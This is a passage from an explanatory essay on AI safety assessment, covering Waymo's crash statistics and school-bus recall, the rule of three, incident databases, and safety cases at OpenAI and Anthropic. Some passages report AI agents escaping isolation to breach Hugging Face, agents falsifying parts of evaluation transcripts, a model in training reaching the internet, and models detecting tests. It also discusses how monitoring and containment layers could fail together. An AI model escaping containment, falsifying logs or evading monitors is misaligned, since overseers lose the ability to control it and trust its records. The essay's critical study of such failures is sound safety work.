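Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell the others, so treating the agents as independent throughout would underestimate how many would escape.

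These incidents are weak evidence for Khlaaf's claim that security work can't replace a safety assessment, since better security would have prevented the harm. They are stronger evidence for the joint process that Qi and colleagues want. Security engineers were needed to judge how well the isolation would hold, and safety assessors were needed to consider how a failure would affect other companies.

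### Hindsight, selection and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A hacking test produces suspicious activity by design, so the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27 may have had good reason to think it normal. The testers' unease about GPT-4o is hard to judge without knowing how often they feel uneasy about harmless updates. Suppose 5 updates in 100 are harmful, and testers have doubts about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of the 23 updates they doubted, or 17%, would be harmful. Blocking all 23 might still be right if the harm were serious, but the company would delay almost five harmless updates for every harmful one it stopped.

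Hindsight can also make remedies look better than they are. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors for the investigation so that they could better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current monitoring benefited from that work, it may be less effective against an unfamiliar attack.

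Uber likewise simulated the Tempe crash with its revised software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But its engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped holding back emergency braking. It was testing at no more than 25 mph, however, so the result doesn't show whether the change would cause dangerous false alarms at 45 mph.

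Records can be unreliable when the system under investigation can alter them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR also had too much material for its team to read, so it had to use AI agents to analyse much of it, although it describes them as often unreliable.

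Investigators also mostly study cases in which something went wrong. If a careful assessment prevents a death, there is no crash to investigate. The public learns of many AI incidents only when a company discloses them or an outsider notices. The known cases are therefore a selected sample and can't show how often a weak assessment leads to harm. For example, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times under much the same management without killing anyone there.

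Without a comparison group, it is difficult to say how much a better assessment would have helped. Uber changed its software, staffing, training and maximum speed at about the same time, so even a perfect record afterwards wouldn't show which change mattered. Investigators who look for gaps in a company's safety procedures after an accident will usually find some. If nine in ten developers had no formal safety plan, finding that nine in ten of those with a fatal accident had none would not be evidence that a plan prevents accidents. Investigators would also have to look for the same gaps at companies that had no accident.

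## Safety records of deployed systems

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one of them killed someone there. That number alone doesn't show whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. A comparison needs a count of harms, a measure of exposure such as miles driven, and a second group that faced similar conditions. If the invented hospital counts 5 overdoses in 50,000 orders, its rate is 1 in 10,000. To learn whether the assistant makes care safer, the managers also need the rate for doctors who treat similar patients without it.

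Driverless taxis have the best-documented safety records of any deployed AI system. Companies that run them in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and one company also publishes its mileage.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its website, Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below are rough calculations from Waymo's figures and treat the human rate as exact.

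| Crashes in which | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| A pedestrian was injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| A cyclist was injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

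For crashes with injuries, the percentage reduction was largest when only one vehicle was involved. Waymo had 2 such crashes, and human drivers would have had 72. The reduction was nearly as large for collisions between vehicles at intersections (15 against 404) and smallest for rear-end collisions (88 against 169). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers of the first 56.7 million miles, had found the largest reduction at intersections.

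Waymo adjusts the human figures in several ways. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates, and counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its own cars use, which excludes freeways. Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this last correction, the human figure for injury crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%.

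Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but would appear twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, and 3.3 vehicles involved in those crashes over the same distance.

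The intervals account only for random variation, not for error from a badly chosen benchmark. They also leave out crashes that Waymo couldn't classify. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the 95% reduction to 90%.

Most of this analysis comes from the company that sells the rides, although anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the method. Companies had filed 1,692 reports with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved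 a human driving the vehicle. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these more serious crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but even if the researchers had wrongly dismissed another 64, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower. They also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less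 often. This probably explains why rear-end collisions show the smallest reduction in Waymo's figures.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the 35% and 90% figures cover different sets of crashes and different years. IIHS also used human crashes from the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The choice of benchmark may account for a good part of the gap.

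IIHS also relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no other company publishes enough to calculate a rate. Over the whole period, the researchers found 89 reportable crashes involving Waymo's vehicles, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. These counts do not show which company was safest. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting.

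Critics also question which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman, who writes about the safety of driverless cars, points out that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to compare against, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

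Axios quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver, but whether this holds depends on which crashes are counted. In the table above, human drivers would have had about 19 times as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths as Waymo, but fewer than 6 times as many with any injury.

### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on before the bus had finished. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes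 classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 10 | Waymo files a formal recall, listing 12 traffic citations and no collisions |
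| January 12, 2026 | A corrected car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| November 9 | NHTSA says it is investigating whether the correction worked |

The January case had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented this, because the remote worker made the error.

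By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes and Atlanta's schools nine, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Both districts asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the correction. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

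The fault that led to the recall would not have changed any number in Waymo's crash table, because no car hit anybody. Waymo's cars could be far safer than human drivers on average and still endanger children in one recurring situation. That hazard would appear in the crash rate only after enough children had been hurt.

Human drivers also pass school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in January, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison between human drivers and Waymo's cars would need the number of passes per encounter with a stopped bus, but Waymo's chief safety officer said only that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. The 12 citations in about seven weeks amount to about 1 per 1,200 encounters if that means 2,000 a week, or about 1 per 5,000 if it means 9,000. Either rate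 would be too low if many passes went uncited.

Even if Waymo's cars did better than people, the company would have good reason to remove the fault, because it can correct its whole fleet in two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. A reply on Koopman's blog predicts that people will judge driverless cars incident by incident for years, whatever the average statistics show, because society will demand it.

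### The rule of three

A hospital whose assistant has injured nobody still can't claim that its risk is zero. Suppose each order has the same probability p of injuring a patient, and that orders are independent. The chance of n orders in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

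When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of no more than 1 harmful order in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 orders without an injury, or about seven months of use. For the rate of 1 in 100,000 that the blocking program was supposed to achieve, it needs 300,000 orders without an injury, which would take six years. For the managers' limit of one injured patient every ten years, it needs 30 years without an injury.

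A system also has to be much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. An assistant that injures 1 patient per 10,000 orders on average has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 orders without an injury, while one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need this many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse:

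3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites the paper as an argument for finding measures besides side-by-side comparisons.

IIHS found no fatal crashes in the reports it studied. Having no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles puts the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human death rate. The record was therefore compatible with Waymo's fleet being either much more dangerous or much safer than human drivers. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

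Koopman calls Waymo's statements that it is already saving lives "hype". He uses a round figure of 300 million miles for the distance Waymo would need to drive without a death, and he estimated that this would take about 20 years at 50,000 rides a week. By October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, and at that rate the distance would take about three years. His timetable is out of date, but his objection about deaths still applies because the strong evidence concerns injuries. Fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, since a rare fault at high speed could kill without adding much to the injury count.

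Koopman's other objection is harder to answer by driving more miles. The rule assumes that p stays the same, and he calls it wildly favourable to assume that software updates never create a new defect. The school-bus fault is an example. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but the August release introduced a fault that could not have been found during those miles. Counting only the miles driven between that release and the November correction would leave at most about 22 million. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound would be about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, over 12 times the human rate.

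Most of the software stays the same from one release to the next, so discarding all the miles driven on earlier versions would be too strict. Waymo pools data from its different versions, and notes that researchers do the same for automatic braking systems from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average effect of the technology, but it doesn't show that the newest version is as safe as the earlier ones.

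A safety record also can't support claims about a new use of the system, even if the software stays the same. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it can't support a claim about freeways or about winter in Minneapolis. Likewise, 30,000 orders from the hospital's general wards wouldn't support a claim about the kidney ward. The cases in a record may also not be independent. If one patient gets the same wrong dose on ten days, those ten orders amount to only one test of the assistant.

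### Device reports and incident databases

Most AI systems have much weaker safety data than Waymo. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as some malfunctions. Doctors and patients can also report problems, but don't have to. The agency cautions that nobody can calculate how often an event happens from these reports alone, because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people used the device.

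The invented hospital shows how the counts could mislead. When a patient with failing kidneys gets worse after an overdose, the doctor may blame the disease and report nothing. Suppose a pharmacist at a second hospital, which uses the same assistant, traces four such cases to the dosing table and reports them. The second hospital would have four reports and the first none, although their patients face the same danger and the second hospital is more likely to correct the table.

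Recall counts are also hard to interpret, because they reflect how often a manufacturer decides to issue a recall rather than how many people are injured. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles but involved no injuries, and Waymo had already updated every car by the time it filed the report. A company that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls than a careless competitor.

Public incident databases cover a wider range of systems. The AI Incident Database, the best known, collects reports of harm and near misses. *When it comes to AI incidents* cites entries including one about a voice assistant that recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old and another about a trading agent that sent away 55.5 units of a cryptocurrency after allegedly fraudulent prompts. Each incident counts as one entry, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much people suffered.

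*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates an incident rate for driverless cars from such entries. It divides incidents by the 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and gets 1.67 per million miles. This is slightly lower than the human figure it cites, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two are hard to compare. As the paper warns, the incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police, and they come from several places, while the miles come only from California. The human figure also counts crashes rather than the vehicles in them, the mismatch in Waymo's example of two drivers.

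The database also seems to miss most incidents. A rate of 1.67 per million miles over 23.4 million miles implies about 39 incidents. IIHS counted 977 separate incidents that companies reported to NHTSA in roughly the same years. The areas and definitions differ, and one database entry may cover several events, but the gap is too large to treat the database as a complete record. Journalists and volunteers are more likely to notice a death or a strange failure than a minor collision.

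Official crash counts can change for reasons unrelated to safety. NHTSA at first required companies to report any contact that might have caused damage, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. In June 2025 it raised the threshold, so later reports could fall even if the cars drove as before. More driving can also raise the number of crashes while the crash rate falls.

Percentages of crashes have a similar weakness because they can't show who crashes more often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven cars. This method needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that files reports. In Waymo's own figures, rear-end collisions make up 48% of injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers. Waymo has about half as many rear-end collisions per mile as human drivers, but someone who saw only the percentages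 might think it had a growing problem with them.

Injury rates for language models are usually unavailable. A car's sensors register a collision, but a chatbot's developer may never learn that someone followed its advice and ended up in hospital. Calculating a rate would require both the developer's count of conversations and the hospital's patient records.

### Common harms and rare ones

Operating data work best for harms that happen often, leave a trace and can be compared with a known amount of exposure to the system. If the hospital's assistant did injure five patients a year, the managers would soon have cases to investigate, provided someone connected the injuries with the assistant.

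They could learn sooner by counting events that come before the harm. On the original figures, the assistant drafts 100 excessive doses a year and doctors reject 90 of them, or 18 for every injured patient. A pharmacist reviewing these rejected drafts monthly would see seven or eight each time, nearly all for patients with poor kidney function. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault similarly, by investigating an increase in passes before any had caused a collision.

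A deployed system's safety record cannot rule out a rare catastrophe. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly probability above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions. To assess the risk of such catastrophes, assessors have to rely on risk models and on tests of the separate steps that could lead to one.

Operating data also arrive too late to inform the first decision to release a system. A hospital that first uses a system in one ward limits the possible harm but collects evidence slowly. Waymo tests each new version of its software against acceptance criteria before release, and uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process worked.

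## Safety cases that combine the evidence

In a safety case, the hospital would combine its hazard lists, test results, trial with doctors and estimated probabilities into one argument that other people can check. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote a 2007 British defence standard, under which the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment.

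A safety case has a top claim about the system, divided into subclaims that each have their own evidence. It also includes the context, meaning the conditions in which the claims should hold, and should include any remaining doubts. The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, explains why the evidence supports each subclaim and why the subclaims together support the top claim. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and context, and a mark for claims that still lack support.

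### A case for the medication assistant

Suppose the hospital has installed the program that blocks doses above the limit for a patient's kidney function, and the managers will accept an average of one injured patient a year from all the assistant's hazards together. The top claim is that the assistant will injure no more patients than that. The context is adult in-patients on general wards, 200 common drugs, one record system and 50,000 orders a year, with a doctor approving every order. The figures are again invented.

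| Subclaim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessors have listed every hazard that could use up much of the limit | A pharmacist's FMEA and an engineer's STPA | Each list has hazards that are missing from the other |
| 2. No more than 10 excessive doses a year get past the blocking program | Tests on last year's records | The program uses the latest kidney result on file, which may be old |
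| 3. Doctors miss no more than 1 in 10 of those | A trial in which doctors saw 200 planted bad drafts and missed 20 | The doctors knew it was an exercise |
| 4. Nobody can alter the dosing table unnoticed | A threat model and a simulated attack | The simulated attackers had only a week |
| 5. If an estimate is wrong, the hospital will find out within a few months | Records from a pilot on one ward, and investigations of past dosing errors | Doctors may blame an overdose on the patient's disease |

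A small risk model joins subclaims 2 and 3. Experts judge that half of the overdoses that reach a patient will cause an injury, so the expected number is:

10 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.5 injured patients a year

The kidney hazard therefore uses half the limit, which leaves 0.5 for everything else.

The tests under subclaim 2 show what the program did with last year's patients. They support a claim about next year only if next year's patients are similar, so the author has to state that assumption and justify it.

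Subclaim 3 is weaker than it looks. Doctors missed 20 of the 200 planted drafts, but their true miss rate could be about 15%, which would raise the expected injuries to 0.75 a year. A bigger problem is that the trial was too easy, because its planted drafts came with correct kidney results, and an out-of-date result can mislead both the program and the doctor. If doctors miss half of the real overdoses, the hospital can expect 2.5 injured patients a year.

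The managers could fix that with a better trial, but no trial can settle subclaim 1, so it remains the weakest. Suppose the pharmacist listed 20 hazards and the engineer 18, with 12 on both lists. The fish-counting method used earlier for the car study gives an estimated total of 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30 hazards. The two analysts found 26 between them, so at least four are probably missing. Any one of those could injure a patient every year, and the other evidence might not reveal it before the first injury. More searching would find some of the missing hazards but could never show that none remained.

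The managers might reasonably approve the assistant for one ward at first, and reopen the case if the software, the patients or the drug list changed.

### What AI developers took from safety engineering

Researchers began writing safety cases for the most capable AI models in 2024, mostly as sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared this literature with older practice. They found that AI researchers had borrowed the definition of a safety case, some of the notation and the reputation from that practice. Two influential papers justify the method by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the AI version leaves out the techniques those industries rely on. They also note that none of the AI safety case research they list had gone through formal peer review.

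Their main complaint is that most of the AI cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. They test it, for example against bird strikes, but they wouldn't claim it was safe merely because it had passed. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would cover choices such as what to remove from the training data.

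The comparison is fair but limited. An engine's designers can calculate how a change to a blade will affect its strength, whereas AI developers, as Khlaaf pointed out, design how a model learns but not what it learns. A record of careful training decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a model than a design record is about an engine, so the safety case has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues similarly concede that formal proofs of correctness will probably be difficult to apply to general-purpose models.

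They also found missing arguments. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A low score on a hacking test can support that claim only if the safety case explains why the test tasks resemble real attacks and why the testers probably saw the model's best performance.

Researchers also disagree about when a developer's safety culture matters. One proposal implies that arguments about safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they matter more for more capable systems, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people around it. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, since OpenAI kept running the tests after its staff had seen several warnings.

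### What counts as a hazard

Feakins and colleagues follow ISO/IEC in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Much of the AI literature considers only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal that a model pursues becomes a hazard only when somebody can foresee enough deaths, and who decides how many are enough.

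Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the kidney hazard qualifies as a hazard before assessors rate how severe the harm could be. An author who applies the severity test first will leave it out before anyone has rated it, along with most of the harm a sycophantic chatbot could do.

The paper's own example still has part of this problem. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, so it has the same cut-off. It also treats a model's ability to help with weapons as a hazardous event, although an ability is a source of harm that exists before any event occurs. The example does show controls at each stage, from development to use after release. But its evidence comes from published research on various models, so a developer would have to replace nearly all of it to make a case for a particular system.

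If assessors treat human extinction as infinitely bad, probability times severity is infinite for any probability above zero, and no safeguard can lower it. Feakins and colleagues use the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which in Britain lets the person responsible stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works for a chemical plant, but no cost would be disproportionate if the harm were infinite, so the rule helps only when somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

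### Cases for training and reports on risk

Developers have started to adopt parts of the method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

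The accompanying guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. According to The Indian Express, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model by staff or customers. Some of the guidelines would protect the evidence used in safety cases. Under these, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and stop further progress if the rate passes a set limit. They should also keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, because falsified transcripts would invalidate even a well-argued safety case.

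OpenAI had a recent reason to write a safety case. On September 20, a model in training got limited internet access through a network configuration flaw, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. That event would be direct evidence against a subclaim that models in training cannot reach the internet. Its author would have to explain what had changed before making the claim again.

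By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process that it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages:

1. **Research:** staff train and test the model in isolated environments.
2. **Internal deployment:** employees use it for practical work, with access to more of the company's systems.
3. **External deployment:** it becomes available to people and organizations outside.

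A model has to pass a safety review to advance. During research, OpenAI's safety argument relies mostly on containment and monitoring because the company is less certain how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, the argument depends more on the model behaving well and on controls in the surrounding system.

At every stage it uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. A good safety case would have to include an argument that the layers don't fail together, because an agent clever enough to get past the first layer may well be better than average at getting past the second.

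OpenAI has plenty of material for such an argument. According to its governance framework, it draws on model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, expert advice, experience with other models, monitoring after release and, where relevant, investigations of serious incidents. That list doesn't explain how the company weighs a bad result from one source against a good result from another.

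Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports instead. As thezvi describes the February 2026 version of its policy, each report covers the company's threat models, evidence, safeguards and risk analysis, and reviews past decisions. A new report is due every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a significant new model between reports, it explains how the model changes the previous assessment. If an internal model also needs such an explanation, Anthropic has 30 days to provide it after realizing this. Thezvi objects that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive about every two months, and that nothing in this process stops a release.

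A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe enough, whereas a risk report can serve its purpose even if its conclusion is that a model is fairly dangerous. Anthropic also intends to report a model's total risk even when competitors' models already pose the same danger. A regulator adding up the risk would need that total, because a risk that several companies share can still hurt customers and bystanders.

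### Who reviews them and what outsiders can check

OpenAI makes the first judgement about its own models. The November post says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, without saying how often, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said that it had formally requested two delays to models and had asked for more information before a final review on many other occasions. This suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever it is given, though nobody outside can see the cases it let through.

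Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, though it says it will work towards comprehensive, public external review. Thezvi asks why the company would ever skip the review, since the reports don't coincide with releases and a review wouldn't delay anything.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations that will work partly inside the company. It said their work would complement its safety cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also linked the plan to the independent assessments it had promised in a White House accord.

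The assignment of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looks much like part of a safety case. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that its six-person team will assess over four months:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
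- If a model did reason its way towards it, the reasoning would be detectable.

The fourth claim supports the third. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use might only mean that subversion went unnoticed. A reader who saw only a list of four passes would miss this dependence, which is a practical reason to write it out.

Another organization, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see safety case documentation. It can't publish results about internal-only models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

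Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

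These limits matter most for the subclaim about missing hazards. An assessor with the right data can check a test that OpenAI has already run, but hearing what employees complain about to each other helps uncover problems that nobody has tested for.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and the public may then learn that information is missing but not what it is.

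OpenAI has since suggested a wider version of the idea, reported on December 1, in which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The proposal would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI published its own models' figures, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist also acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. A safety case that began from such a threshold would depend on a measurement that only the developer could make.

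### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore installations, railways and the armed forces followed, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation. The long use of safety cases suggests that engineers and regulators find them helpful. It doesn't show how many accidents they have prevented, because nuclear plants also have inspectors, trained operators and strict design rules, and nobody has run a comparable plant without a safety case.

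The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", a term from the review.

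Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight, as other accident investigators do. But his finding about the attitude of the people who wrote the safety case is useful to the hospital, because people who already believe a system is safe have little reason to look hard for evidence that it isn't.

Controlled studies of safety cases are scarce. Accidents are too rare for a study to compare accident rates, but researchers could plant errors in the evidence for an invented system and see how many two groups of reviewers find. One group would get the evidence arranged as a safety case, and the other would get the same evidence without the argument. If the first group found more errors, that would be a reason to prefer safety cases. If it found fewer, perhaps because a fluent argument had reassured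 the reviewers, the companies would want to know before building their procedures around safety cases.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has raised a version of this worry. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. He would rather have companies publish risk reports. Thezvi, writing about Anthropic's policy, argues more bluntly that a company can always convince itself with a safety case if the release matters enough.

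Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose 1 in 5 proposed systems is unsafe, and developers manage to write a convincing case for 95% of the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones. Among systems with a convincing case, the share that is unsafe is:

(0.2 × 0.90) ÷ (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

A reader would have estimated 20% without the safety case, so the case added little information. If independent reviewers approved only 30% of the unsafe systems, and safe systems at the same rate as before, the share of approved systems that are unsafe would fall to about 7%. The value of the review depends almost entirely on how often it rejects unsafe systems.

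Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he asks for. This is a fair account of the ideal, but the Nimrod safety case was written in the industry that the ideal comes from, where there was a standard to follow. Telling AI developers to adopt established practice therefore won't by itself prevent paper safety.

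One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read one alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution about replacing safety cases, but it gives little evidence about whether a second team paid to find faults would find more of them.

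An easier remedy is to record the evidence against each subclaim next to the evidence for it, and to require a written answer to each objection. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update had no such record in which to enter their doubts, and OpenAI went ahead based on its measurements. In the hospital, the pharmacist might write that three overdoses in the pilot involved kidney results more than a day old, and the managers couldn't approve the assistant until somebody had answered that entry. The team writing the case can still leave out the doubt that would defeat it, so somebody outside the team needs access to the evidence and the right to add entries.
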